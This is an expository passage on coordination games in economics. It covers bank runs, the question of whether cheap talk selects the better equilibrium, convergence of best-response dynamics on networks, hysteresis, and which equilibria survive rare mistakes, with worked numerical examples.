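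A deep slump doesn't prove that an economy has moved to a worse equilibrium, because complementarity also amplifies ordinary shocks. In one of Cooper and John's examples, an extra unit of output in one sector raises output in the other by half a unit. This response is too weak to create more than one equilibrium with trade, but it still doubles the effect of a shock. If outside spending directly raises each sector's output by 1 unit, each sector's output rises by 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units in total.

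### Bank runs

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, describe a bank whose depositors have a threshold best response. (This is Douglas Diamond, not Peter.) Each depositor puts in 1, and the bank invests it. The investment pays R if the bank waits, but only 1 if the bank has to end it early. Some depositors will turn out to need their money early, and only they will know it. To insure people against this, the bank promises r, which is more than 1, to anyone who withdraws early. If a share f of depositors withdraw, each of those who wait gets

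R(1 − rf) / (1 − f),

or nothing if the bank has run out. For example, suppose R = 2 and r = 1.25.

| Share who withdraw early, f | 25% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for waiting | 1.83 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0 |

A depositor who can wait should withdraw only if more than 60% do. Depositors who need money early are committed players. If they make up 25% of depositors, there is an equilibrium in which only they withdraw, and they get 1.25 while the others get 1.83. In the other equilibrium, a run, everyone tries to withdraw, so 80% get 1.25 and the rest get nothing. The average is then 1. Depositors would have been better off without the bank, since investing on their own would have given them a certain 1 early or 2 later.

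A withdrawal never helps another depositor, so the equilibrium with fewer withdrawals is better for everyone. Withdrawals are not complements over the whole range, though. When f rises from 80% to 100%, the average payment to those who try to withdraw falls from 1.25 to 1 while waiting still pays nothing, so the gain from withdrawing shrinks but stays positive. The two-step proof above still works because it uses only spillovers and best responses.

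In this model, a run can start without bad news about the bank's investments. Diamond and Dybvig argue that almost anything that changes expectations could set one off. A bank that promised only r = 1 would be safe from runs, but its depositors could do just as well by investing on their own. People may still deposit in a bank that promises more if they think a run is unlikely enough.

### Would talking solve the problem?

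If one equilibrium is better for everyone, people who can talk seem likely to agree on it. Langtry and colleagues make this argument for threshold games in which action 1 has strictly positive spillovers, and prove that the largest equilibrium is the only coalition-proof one. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group can agree on another plan that is better for all its members and that no smaller group among them would then abandon. When joining costs 4.5, the equilibrium in which nobody joins is not coalition-proof, because all ten could agree to join and none of them would want to break the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the equilibrium in which nobody joins is coalition-proof because, although all ten would like an agreement to join, each would then break it.

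Aumann objected in 1990 that an agreement may carry no information even when keeping it would be an equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the objection with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. Suppose Artemis says she will hunt stag. If she expects Calliope to believe her, she will want to do it, so Farrell and Rabin call the promise self-committing. But it is not self-signalling, because Artemis would want Calliope to believe it even if she planned to hunt rabbits, since she would then get 8 if Calliope hunted stag and 7 if Calliope didn't. Artemis would make the promise whatever she planned to do, so Calliope learns nothing from it.

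Whether this objection applies depends on spillovers as well as best responses. In the original joining version, someone who stays out gets 0 whatever the others do, and so has no reason to promise falsely to join. Suppose instead that each player who joins gives 1 to every other player, while the cost stays at 4.5. The best responses don't change, but someone who plans to stay out would get 9 if all the others joined, and so has a reason to mislead them. In the arms race, a player who plans to buy weapons would still prefer that the others didn't, and so also has a reason to mislead them.

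The objection persuaded Harsanyi, who had earlier worked with Selten on a theory of how to choose between equilibria. That theory gave weight both to whether an equilibrium was better for everyone and to risk dominance, which favours the action that is safer when the other player is equally likely to choose either. In 1995 Harsanyi wrote that he would now use only risk dominance. Farrell and Rabin saw merit in Aumann's argument but suspected that talking would still help the hunters a good deal.

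Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona. In each pair, one player sent a written note stating their intended action, and then both players chose. The payoffs gave every sender a reason to promise the riskier action, as in the stag hunt, and senders did so in 95% of the notes. Both players chose that action in 86% of pairings, compared with 13% to 21% without notes. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders promised cooperation in 79% of the notes, but only 12% of those who promised it cooperated. So writing a promise down wasn't enough to make people keep it, but when keeping it was an equilibrium, the promise changed the outcome even though it could have been self-serving.

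Play was closer to what Aumann predicted when senders had to choose their action before writing the note, as Farrell had suggested in 1988 might happen. A sender who has already chosen the safe action has only to gain from misleading the other player, but one who is still undecided may persuade herself to aim for the better equilibrium by writing the message.

Other experiments that Charness describes had weaker results. Clark and colleagues let both players send messages in a game where Aumann's objection applies. Players announced the riskier action 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. With payoffs from an experiment by Cooper and others, in which the safe action paid the same whatever the other player did, players chose the riskier action 77% of the time. This fits Aumann's argument, but it isn't a clean test, because the new payoffs also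 reduced how sure a player needed to be that the other would choose the riskier action, from 87.5% to 80%. Payoffs alone can't explain the low rate of 42% either, because one of Charness's games also required 87.5%, and players there chose the riskier action 91% of the time. This evidence counts against the strong claim that such promises carry no information, but it doesn't support relying on talk to reach the better equilibrium.

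Talk has a different problem in the crowding version, where no equilibrium is better for everyone. Each of the ten would like to announce that they are going to the beach and be believed. Farrell and Rabin expect such conflicting announcements to cancel out, and note that arguing over who gives way can use up much of the benefit of coordinating.

Players who choose in turn don't need to trust promises. Langtry and colleagues prove that when players move in turn and correctly anticipate later responses, the largest equilibrium is the only outcome, whatever the order. They again assume strictly positive spillovers, and that indifferent players act. In the joining version, the last player joins if at least five others have. Earlier players anticipate this, so the first joins, knowing that the other nine will follow. Even if the first four stayed out by mistake, the fifth would join, because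 five more players could follow.

Aumann's objection doesn't apply here, because later players respond to what earlier players did, not to what they say. But the argument works only if everyone can see earlier choices and nobody can reverse them. Depositors can't prevent a run this way, because someone who leaves money in the bank in the morning can still withdraw it in the afternoon.

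## Where do best-response dynamics end up?

Best-response dynamics is a simple model of people, such as depositors, commuters and app users, who can change their minds but rarely work out in advance how everyone else will react. Each player looks at what the others are doing now and switches if the other action would give them a higher payoff. An indifferent player doesn't switch. Whether the switching ever stops can depend on whether players revise their actions one at a time or all at once.

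In the joining version with a cost of 4.5, a player joins if at least five others do. If four or fewer players have joined, the threshold is met for nobody, so participation falls to zero. If six or more have joined, it is met for everybody, so participation rises to ten. In both cases, the timing of revisions doesn't affect the outcome.

With exactly five members, everybody wants to switch. If all ten revise at once, the members and the outsiders keep swapping places indefinitely. If they revise one at a time, the first mover decides the outcome. If a member leaves, the remaining four leave too, whereas if an outsider joins, the other outsiders also join. Five members is therefore the tipping point, and both outcomes are equally likely if the first mover is chosen at random.

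In the crowding version, if everyone revises at once, the beach soon alternates between empty and full from any starting number except five. If people revise one at a time, each switch brings the number at the beach one step closer to five, where it stops.

The alternation depends on everyone revising at the same moment. Suppose instead that each person reconsiders on any given day with probability one half. Starting from an empty beach, the chance that exactly five people go on the first day is about a quarter. If too many or too few go, some people switch in response the next day, and the group reaches an equilibrium after about six days on average.

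### An equilibrium within 2n moves

Coordinating players can reach an equilibrium from any starting point in at most 2n single moves, where n is the number of players. Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, proves this by making all the upward moves before any downward ones.

First, let outsiders who want to join do so one at a time until none wants to join. Nobody leaves during this stage, so each player moves at most once and the stage takes at most n moves. Then let members who want to leave do so one at a time until none wants to leave. This also takes at most n moves.

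The result is an equilibrium because the departures never make anyone want to join. No outsider wants to join when the second stage begins, and each departure makes joining less attractive. Those who leave don't want to return, because they preferred to be out when they left and the group has only shrunk since. When the departures stop, nobody wants to switch. The proof also works if the departures come first.

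The order of the two stages can change the result. Suppose that, of the ten people who need 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10 others, only the last four have joined. If joining comes first, the other six all join, and then the people who need ten and nine others leave. That takes eight moves and ends at the equilibrium with eight members. If leaving comes first, all four members leave, because each sees at most three others. The people who need 0, 1 and 2 others then join, which leads to the equilibrium with three members after seven moves.

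If each mover is picked at random, play eventually stops at an equilibrium. From any point in play, the next 2n draws have at least a (1/n)²ⁿ chance of following a path to an equilibrium, so the probability of never settling is zero. This bound is almost no help in estimating how quickly play settles, since for ten players it is one in a hundred billion billion.

Como, Durand and Fagnani (2020), in *Optimal targeting in super-modular games*, study the same random process when some players always act. They assume that everyone strictly prefers to act when all the others do. Everyone then ends up acting with probability one if and only if the remaining players could all join one after another without anyone leaving. In the joining version, five permanent members are enough to bring in the other five, but five members who are free to leave succeed only half the time.

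### A fixed order can go round forever

Players who revise one at a time in a fixed order do not always reach an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 copies player 3, player 2 copies player 1, and player 3 copies player 2. Only player 1 acts at first, and the players revise in the order 2, 1, 3.

| | Start | 2 revises | 1 revises | 3 revises | 2 revises | 1 revises | 3 revises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
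| **Player 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Player 2** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After six moves they are back where they started. All three acting and none acting are both equilibria, but this order never reaches either. In the order 1, 2, 3, everyone has copied player 3 by the end of the first round and play stops. With random order, two players want to switch whenever the three disagree, and only one of those two switches would produce agreement. Each switch therefore has an even chance of ending the process, which takes two switches on average. For a one-way ring of any length, *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs* (2016) constructs a two-stage order of moves that ends at an equilibrium.

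The cycle is possible only because the links are one-sided. With symmetric links and players of a single type, every switch raises the potential function, so play can't return to an earlier position, whatever order the players switch in. If all links count equally, we can place each threshold halfway between two whole numbers. Each switch then raises the potential by at least one half, so the number of switches can't exceed six times the number of links plus twice the number of players.

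Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016), in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, proved that a network with mutual links almost surely reaches an equilibrium if all its players are coordinating or all are anti-coordinating. This holds whatever the network's shape and however thresholds vary among players. Players may revise one at a time or partly together, like the bathers who reconsider with probability one half. The three people who each go to the gym only if the next one does not are all anti-coordinating, but their links are one-sided and they have no equilibrium.

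Ramazi and colleagues conclude that uneven networks, varied thresholds and partly overlapping revisions can't by themselves explain why a population keeps switching. There must be another cause, such as imitation or a mixture of coordinating and anti-coordinating players. Cao and colleagues found that many links between these two types can produce lasting swings. *Coevolution of Actions and Opinions in Networks of Coordinating and Anti-Coordinating Agents* shows that populations of a single type still reach an equilibrium when players revise their opinions along with their actions.

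### Which equilibria can play still reach?

For coordinating players, the two-stage process also gives the range of equilibria that play can reach. Assuming that no player is ever indifferent, Neary proves that all departures followed by all arrivals leads to the smallest equilibrium that any sequence of single best responses can reach from the current position. All arrivals followed by all departures leads to the largest, and other orders may reach equilibria in between.

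In Neary's own example, six people each act if more than 60% of their friends do.

```
P---Q---R---S---T
        |
        U
```

Q and S each need both of their friends to act, R needs two of its three, and P, T and U each need their only friend. There are four equilibria: nobody acts; everybody acts; only P, Q, R and U act; or only R, S, T and U act.

Suppose Q, R, S and T are acting at first. The range then runs from nobody to everybody, so it contains all four equilibria, but play can't reach the one in which P, Q, R and U act. To get there, S and T would have to stop, but they support each other until R stops. R stops only if Q and U are both inactive. After that, Q and U won't start without R, and R won't start without at least one of them, so all three stay inactive.

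Three people want to switch at the start, and each possible first move narrows the range.

| First move | Equilibria still within reach |
|---|---|
| P starts | everybody |
| U starts | R, S, T and U; or everybody |
| Q stops | nobody; or R, S, T and U |

If each mover is chosen at random, play ends with everyone acting in half of runs, with only R, S, T and U acting in a third, and with no one acting in a sixth.

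Neary proves that the range can only shrink as people revise, even if several revise at once, so an equilibrium that drops out never comes back within reach. But the range may stop shrinking while it still contains more than one equilibrium. For example, if five of the ten people in the joining version keep swapping places with the other five, both equilibria remain within reach forever.

Finding these limits is easy, but tracing play backwards can be hard. *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks* (Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar, 2012) shows that under simultaneous revision, it is NP-complete to decide whether any earlier position could have led to a given one.

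### When everyone revises at once

When players revise simultaneously on a network with symmetric links, they eventually either stop changing their actions or alternate between two action profiles. Adam and colleagues prove this for coordinating players on any such network, whatever the thresholds and the starting point. *Bifurcations in Boolean Networks* (2011) credits the original proof for threshold rules to Goles and Olivos (1981).

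Adam and colleagues make the result easier to see by doubling the network. Each player has two copies, one for odd days and one for even days, and each odd-day copy is linked only to the even-day copies of that player's friends. Each day, that day's copies respond to what their friends' copies did the day before.

Copies that revise on the same day have no links to each other, so the result is the same whether they move together or one after another. Simultaneous revision in the original network therefore works like one-at-a-time revision in the doubled network, where every switch raises the potential function and switching must eventually stop. After that, each player repeats one action on odd days and one on even days, so a player whose two copies have settled on different actions alternates between them forever.

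This argument assumes that nobody is indifferent, or that a fixed rule settles ties. It also works for anti-coordinating players if the sign of the potential is reversed. Adam and colleagues extend the result to networks in which some pairs of players both want to match and other pairs both want to differ.

The links must be symmetric. If one of the three copying players in the ring starts out active and all three revise at once, the action passes around the ring and returns to that player after three rounds. In matching pennies, play returns to its starting point after four rounds of simultaneous revision.

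Adam and colleagues show that players reach their final pattern within a constant times n² rounds, or within n rounds if the network is a tree or a ring with an even number of players. They note that earlier work on cellular automata, grids of cells that all update by a fixed rule, had found similar bounds. *Fixed Points and 2-Cycles of Synchronous Dynamic Coloring Processes on Trees* (2022) gives simple algorithms for listing the two-round cycles on trees when everyone follows the majority of their neighbours or everyone goes against it.

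### Players who learn from more than the last round

Milgrom and Roberts object to best-response dynamics because a player's forecasts can be wrong in the same way again and again. People who find the beach packed every second day, for example, would presumably notice. Milgrom and Roberts therefore study a much wider class of behaviour called adaptive dynamics.

In adaptive dynamics, players may use any amount of past play, but they must eventually stop responding to old play. For any date, there is a later date from which each player's action must lie within the range of actions that play since the earlier date could justify. An action is justified unless some other action would have done better against everything in the range of the opponents' play since the earlier date. For example, suppose a firm's two rivals have charged 2 and 5, and later 3 and 4. The firm may then respond to any belief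 that puts the first rival's price between 2 and 3 and the second's between 4 and 5.

This class includes best-response dynamics, many kinds of Bayesian learning, and fictitious play, in which players expect others to act as often as they have in the past. In other kinds of games, such learning may never settle. For example, Shapley found in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle forever.

Milgrom and Roberts proved that in a finite game of complements, adaptive play eventually stays between the smallest and largest equilibria. Iterated dominance gives the same bounds, so in the group with thresholds from 0 to 10, only the middle five players' actions are left undetermined. If players sometimes experiment with other actions, the bounds still hold on dates when nobody experiments.

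If there is only one equilibrium, all such learning leads to it from any starting point. But like iterated dominance, the theorem rules out nothing when all ten people have a cost of 4.5. Neary's range is often narrower because it depends on the current position. With four members, for example, it contains only the equilibrium in which nobody joins. However, Neary's result applies only to players who respond to current play, while Milgrom and Roberts allow for memory and learning.

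### How long does it take?

An equilibrium is of little use as a prediction if a group takes years to reach it. In *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, Misiak and Dziubiński (2026) study how quickly best-response dynamics converge when actions are strategic substitutes. In one example, people in a block of flats choose how much to heat their own flat, which also warms the flats next to it.

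Each player chooses an effort between 0 and 1. A player's best response is 1 minus the product of δ and their neighbours' total effort, or 0 if that is negative. Here δ, between 0 and 1, measures how well a neighbour's effort substitutes for one's own. At each step, one randomly chosen player revises their effort. A round is n steps, where n is the number of players.

With two players and δ below 1, both end up making an effort of 1/(1 + δ). Each time the players alternate, the distance from equilibrium is multiplied by δ. At δ = 0.5, ten alternations reduce it about a thousandfold, while at δ = 0.99 the same reduction takes almost 700. Because players are picked at random, the same one often moves twice in a row, so there is only about one useful move per round. At δ = 1, play stops almost at once, because any division of effort that adds up to 1 is an equilibrium. Convergence is therefore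 slowest when δ is just below 1, the value at which the set of equilibria changes.

Misiak and Dziubiński prove something similar for any network. Near a stable equilibrium, the distance to it shrinks exponentially, at a rate of at least roughly 1 + δλ per round in large networks. Here λ is a negative number calculated from the pattern of links among the active players, the smallest eigenvalue of their network. As δ rises towards −1/λ, the rate falls to zero, and beyond that the equilibrium is unstable. For two linked players, λ is −1, so the limit is δ = 1. For four players linked in a row, λ is about −1.62, so the limit is about 0.62.

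Another kind of delay comes from players who do nothing for a long time and then start. Suppose five people live in a row and δ is 0.99. If the two at each end share the work and the middle person does nothing, each pair slowly approaches an effort of about 0.503 per person. As the middle person's two neighbours come down towards that level, their combined effort eventually becomes slightly too low, and the middle person starts to contribute. The row then moves to an equilibrium in which the first, third and fifth people do all the work. Misiak and Dziubiński call this a reshuffle. They warn that if a simulation's stopping rule is too loose, researchers could mistake the earlier pause for an equilibrium.

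The eigenvalues of the whole network don't determine the speed of best-response dynamics. A star of five players has the same eigenvalues as a ring of four plus one isolated player. In simulations with ten runs for each value of δ, the ring was much slower near δ = 0.5, while the star slowed down only a little, at a different value of δ.

These rates apply to continuous effort. Players with only two actions can't approach an equilibrium in ever smaller steps, because every change is a full switch. Even when no one in a group has switched for a while, the next revision may still lead to a large change if someone who wants to switch hasn't yet had a turn.

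### Which equilibrium is play most likely to reach?

Best-response dynamics reach some equilibria from many starting points and others from few. In the ten-player joining version, suppose each player tosses a coin to choose a first action, and then randomly chosen players revise their actions one at a time. The table gives the probability that everyone ends up joining.

| Cost of joining | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
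|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others needed | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Chance that all ten join | 91% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 9% |

Both equilibria exist at all five costs, but a small change in cost makes one of them much more likely. The effect is stronger in large groups, where the share of heads in the coin tosses is rarely far from half. If a hundred people each need 44 of the other 99 to join, about the same share as four out of nine, the chance that everybody joins is 89%, compared with 75% in the group of ten.

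In *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025) estimated such probabilities for networks of thirty people with an average of four friends each. Everyone had a threshold of 37% of their friends and was equally likely to start with either action. People then revised one at a time in random order until play stopped. Xia and colleagues compared networks with few and many closed triangles, and networks with and without hubs, which are people with far more friends than average. For each kind, they used ten networks and ran thirty million simulations on each network.

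In coordination games on every kind of network, best-response dynamics often ended at one of a few equilibria. The most likely was the one in which everybody acted. As in the ten-player game, about half the players act at the start and players need only 37% participation to act, so most are willing to act immediately.

In anti-coordination games, play was especially likely to reach particular equilibria only when the network had hubs. In the most likely equilibria, the hubs all took one action and nearly everyone else took the other. Once the hubs have settled on an action, most of their neighbours have only one sensible choice. Without hubs, many arrangements suit everybody about equally well, and play can end at any of them.

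Xia and colleagues also give an extreme example of how much the number of equilibria can differ. Fifty people stand in a line, again with a threshold of 37%. If they are coordinating, one active neighbour is enough to make a person act, so there are only two equilibria. If they are anti-coordinating, each person acts only if no neighbour does, as in the best-shot game, and there are 1,221,537 equilibria.

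When there are many equilibria, the nearest one tends to be only a few switches away. In a line of five anti-coordinating people who all act, the second and fourth can stop, and everyone is then content. Coordinating people may have to switch more than once. Suppose the first, third and fifth people in a line act and the other two do not. The third person has no active neighbour and stops. The second and fourth then start because their neighbours at the ends are active, and the third starts again.

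Xia and colleagues found a similar pattern in twenty real networks of 16 to 39 members, including school friends, company employees and herds of bison. They measured each network's average path length, which is the average number of links separating two members. In simulations, coordinating players took longer to settle in networks with longer paths (correlation 0.87), while anti-coordinating players settled faster in those networks (correlation −0.48). Path length accounts for about three quarters of the variation in settling time for coordinating players, but less than a quarter for anti-coordinating players.

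### Hysteresis

A group may also fail to return to where it started when conditions change and then change back. This dependence on past conditions is called hysteresis. Suppose all ten people in the joining version have joined, and the cost rises from 4.5 slowly enough that people finish revising before each further rise. Everybody joining and nobody joining are both equilibria at any cost from 0 to 9, so nobody leaves until the cost passes 9, and then everybody does. If the cost then falls, everybody stays out until it drops below 0.

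The gap is smaller when thresholds differ. An example is the group of ten people who need between 0 and 10 others and whose average cost is 4.5, with everyone's cost raised or lowered by the same amount.

| Average cost | Below 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | Above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members as the cost rises | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Members as the cost falls | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

When the cost rises from a low level, the group stays at the largest equilibrium, shrinking from ten members to eight and then to none when the average passes 5. When the cost falls, the group stays at the smallest equilibrium. Three people come back when the average drops below 5, but the next three each need more company than those three provide, so they don't return until it drops below 3. At an average cost of 4.5, the group has eight members if the cost has been rising and three if it has been falling.

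A temporary rise in cost can therefore do lasting harm. If the average cost goes from 4.5 to 4.9 and back, nothing changes. If it goes to 5.1 and back, membership falls from eight to three and the total payoff from 29 to 4.5. To get everybody back through cost alone, the average would have to fall below 3, after which it could return to 4.5 with membership staying at eight.

A short shock may end before enough people respond to change the final outcome. Suppose all ten people in the original joining version have joined at a cost of 4.5, and the cost briefly jumps above 9. If only four leave before it returns to 4.5, the other six still have enough company to stay, and the four come back. If six leave, the remaining four also leave. If five leave, the outcome depends on who moves next.

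The same thing can happen when the spread of thresholds changes instead of the cost. In Granovetter's large crowd, once a wider spread has made participation jump to nearly 100%, it stays there even if the standard deviation returns to 10.

In the crowding version, the number of people who end up on the beach doesn't depend on how many were there before, as long as people revise their choices one at a time. If the value of an empty beach falls from 4.5 to 2.5, two of the five bathers leave. If it then rises back to 4.5, two people join the three who stayed, but they may not be the two who left.

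## Which equilibrium survives occasional mistakes?

Without mistakes, best-response dynamics stop at the first equilibrium they reach, so the outcome depends on where the group started. But people sometimes misread a situation or try something new. Suppose that at each revision, a player takes their best response with probability 1 − ε and the other action with probability ε, where ε is small. Occasionally, enough players err at once to push the group out of one equilibrium and towards another. As a result, the long-run share of time the group spends at each equilibrium does not depend on the starting point.

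Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and Young (1993) studied what happens to these shares as ε goes to zero. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if its share does not also go to zero. Many games have only one stochastically stable equilibrium, even though no player wants to deviate alone from any of the other equilibria.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose all ten players in the joining version revise at once in each round, and joining costs 2.5, so a player joins if at least three others do. If nobody has joined, three mistakes are enough to bring everybody in. The seven outsiders each see three others and join, while the three who erred see only two and leave. That makes seven members, so everyone joins in the next round. Going back to nobody joining takes eight mistakes, because seven would leave three members, and everyone would be in again two rounds later.

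If ε is 1%, the chance of at least three mistakes in a round is about 1 in 8,800, and the chance of at least eight is about 1 in 230 trillion. The group therefore spends almost all its time with everyone joining. The first chance is roughly proportional to ε³ and the second to ε⁸, so the ratio of the first to the second grows without limit as ε falls toward zero.

| Cost of joining | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
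|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes needed, none to all | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Mistakes needed, all to none | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Stochastically stable | all join | all join | both | none join | none join |

At a cost of 4.5, it takes six mistakes to move the group from either equilibrium to the other, because five only produce five members and five outsiders who keep swapping places. Since the number is the same in both directions, the group spends half its time at each equilibrium. At a cost of 3.5, the long-run share of time spent at the equilibrium in which everyone joins approaches 100%. When players choose their starting actions by coin toss and make no mistakes, they have a 75% chance of reaching that equilibrium.

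The same method works when thresholds differ. The ten people who need 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10 others have one equilibrium with three members and another with eight. If the people who need 9 and 10 others both join the smaller group by mistake, the three who need 5 see five others and join. The people who need 6 and 7 then join too, so two mistakes lead to the larger equilibrium. Going back takes three mistakes, such as the people who need 0, 1 and 2 others all staying away in the same round. The equilibrium with eight members is therefore the stochastically stable one.

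In the crowding version, mistakes don't make any of the 252 equilibria more likely than the others, because the players are interchangeable. But they do change who is on the beach. If players revise one at a time and a sixth person goes by mistake, the next of the six to reconsider leaves, who may not be the one who made the mistake. In the long run, each player spends about half the time on the beach.

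### Risk dominance

In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to play either action. Kandori, Mailath and Rob proved that rare mistakes select the risk-dominant equilibrium when everyone in a population plays such a coordination game against everyone else. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, explains that less than half of the population has to err to move play to this equilibrium, while more than half has to err to move play away from it. Young reached the same result for players who see only some of others' past actions, and gave a method for finding the stochastically stable states of other games.

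The selected equilibrium can be worse for everybody. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) uses a stag hunt in which two stag hunters get 8 each and two hare hunters get 6 each. If the players hunt different animals, the hare hunter gets 4 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Against an opponent who is equally likely to hunt either animal, hunting hare yields 5 on average and hunting stag yields 4, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant.

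In a group of ten, hunting stag is a hunter's best response only if at least six of the nine others also hunt stag. This is the same threshold as in the joining version at a cost of 5.5, so it takes four mistakes to go from stag to hare and seven to go back. Rare mistakes therefore select the equilibrium in which everyone hunts hare. In the joining version at that cost, they select the equilibrium in which nobody joins and everyone gets 0, even though all ten players would get 3.5 each if they all joined.

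### How long is the long run?

Suppose Bergin and Lipman's hunters all hunt stag at first and each errs 5% of the time. A group of ten switches to hare when four err in the same round, which happens about once in a thousand rounds. A group of a hundred needs forty to err in the same round, which takes more than 10²⁵ rounds on average. At one round a second, that is tens of millions of times the age of the universe. Hare is stochastically stable in the larger group too, but nobody would ever see that group switch to it.

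In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993), Ellison concluded that when everyone in a large population is equally likely to meet everyone else, history largely determines how they play. Mistakes can matter much sooner if people interact with only a few neighbours.

Suppose the hundred hunters stand in a ring and each hunts with the two people beside them. If one neighbour hunts stag and the other hunts hare, hunting hare yields 4 + 6 = 10 in total and hunting stag yields 8, so one neighbour hunting hare is enough to make someone switch. If two adjacent hunters switch to hare by mistake, each gives the other a reason to continue, and the hunters on either side of them switch in the next round. Without further mistakes, everyone hunts hare within 49 rounds. With an error rate of 5%, two adjacent hunters somewhere in the ring make this mistake together about once every five rounds.

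Returning to stag is much harder: at least fifty of the hundred hunters would have to err, because any two adjacent hunters who stay with hare can start the spread again. Weidenholzer notes that the speed at which a risk-dominant action takes over such a ring does not depend on population size. A bigger ring takes longer to cross, but pairs of mistakes also start the spread in more places.

Later research on the spread of innovations extends this idea to other networks. A new product or practice can become established fairly quickly in a small, close-knit group, then spread from several such groups to everyone else. This happens quickly only if the product or practice needs little enough support from outside the groups that already use it.

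Even when interaction is local, play doesn't always reach the stochastically stable equilibrium quickly. In the random networks that Dall'Asta studied, full participation remains stochastically stable under many conditions in which a few initial adopters could not set off a cascade. But rare mistakes may not be enough to move play out of the many equilibria with less participation. In that case, the stochastically stable equilibrium may be a poor guide to what an observer would see in any reasonable time.

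### When costly mistakes are rarer

So far, every mistake has been equally likely, whatever it costs. Under the logit rule, which Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, applied to players who respond to their neighbours, costly mistakes are rarer. If joining gains a player g compared with staying out, the player joins with probability

e^(g/η) / (1 + e^(g/η)),

where η measures the amount of noise. At η = 1, a player joins 38% of the time if joining would lose them 0.5, but only 1% of the time if it would lose them 4.5. As η goes to zero, the player almost always takes the best response.

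If randomly chosen players revise one at a time by this rule in a game with a potential function P, the long-run share of time spent at each combination of choices is exactly proportional to e^(P/η). To see why, suppose two combinations differ only in whether Ann joins, and P is higher by g when she does. The combination in which she joins is then e^(g/η) times as common as the other, and when Ann revises, she is e^(g/η) times as likely to join as to stay out. Moves between the two combinations are therefore equally frequent in both directions, so the shares stay the same.

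As η goes to zero, the share of time spent at the combination with the highest potential goes to one. In the joining version at a cost of 3.5, P is 10 when all join and 0 when none do, so at η = 1 everyone joining is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as common as nobody joining. At a cost of 5.5, P is −10 when all join, so nobody joining is more common by the same factor. The logit rule selects the same equilibria as equally likely mistakes at every cost in the table above, and both leave a tie at 4.5.

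The two rules can select different equilibria when the gain and loss from joining differ in size. Suppose a player who joins loses 1 if five or fewer others join and gains 3 if six or more do. The threshold is the same as at a cost of 5.5, so equally likely mistakes select the equilibrium in which nobody joins. Under the logit rule, the size of the losses also matters. Starting from nobody, six people must join one after another at a loss of 1 each, for a total of 6, before joining becomes worthwhile. Starting from everybody, four people must leave at a loss of 3 each, for a total of 12, before leaving becomes worthwhile. The logit rule therefore selects the equilibrium in which everyone joins.

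Similar results hold in some models without mistakes. In a follow-up paper, Blume showed that in a symmetric two-by-two coordination game, revising in random order is enough to bring players in a large population to the risk-dominant action if they respond only to a few neighbours.

In *Monotone methods for equilibrium selection under perfect foresight dynamics* (2008), Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer studied players who commit to an action for a random length of time and correctly foresee what others will do. If actions are complements, the potential has a single highest point, and players care enough about the future, expectations can move the population to that point from any starting state. Once the population is close to it, expectations generally can't move it away. Oyama and colleagues also point out that mistakes and small amounts of private information select the same equilibrium in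 two-by-two coordination games, but Kim showed in 1996 that the two can select different equilibria in two-action games with more players.

### Do all mistakes become rare at the same rate?

Bergin and Lipman objected that these predictions depend on an assumption about how likely mistakes are in each equilibrium. If mistakes are experiments, hunters who all hunt stag have little reason to make them, since they already get 8, the highest payoff in the game. Hunters who all hunt hare might experiment more, in the hope of reaching the better equilibrium.

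Suppose hunters err with probability ε when hare is the prevailing choice but only with probability εᵃ when stag is, where a is greater than 1. In a group of ten, it takes four mistakes to leave the stag equilibrium and seven to leave the hare equilibrium, so the chances of leaving are roughly proportional to ε⁴ᵃ and ε⁷, respectively. Stag is therefore stochastically stable if a is greater than 7/4, even though leaving it takes fewer mistakes. In large groups, the critical value of a approaches 3/2. With ε = 1% and a = 2, hunters in the group of ten err once in 10,000 choices when stag prevails, and a spell of stag hunting lasts about fifty times as long as a spell of hare hunting.

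Bergin and Lipman proved that this is a general problem. If error rates can vary with what the group is doing, small rates can be chosen that bring long-run behaviour as close as one likes to any long-run behaviour that is possible without mistakes, such as staying at one particular equilibrium. The rates must shrink at different speeds to change which equilibria are stochastically stable. If the ratio between them stays fixed as they shrink, for example because people always err three times as often in one situation as in another, the same equilibria remain stochastically stable.

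The objection is weaker when people interact locally. Weidenholzer reports an argument by Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi that in a sufficiently large population with local interaction, the prediction doesn't depend on how mistakes arise. In the ring of a hundred hunters, two mistakes can establish hare, but removing it takes at least fifty. The prediction would reverse only if a were more than 25, and this threshold rises with the size of the ring. But this reply only works where an action can spread from a small group to everyone else.

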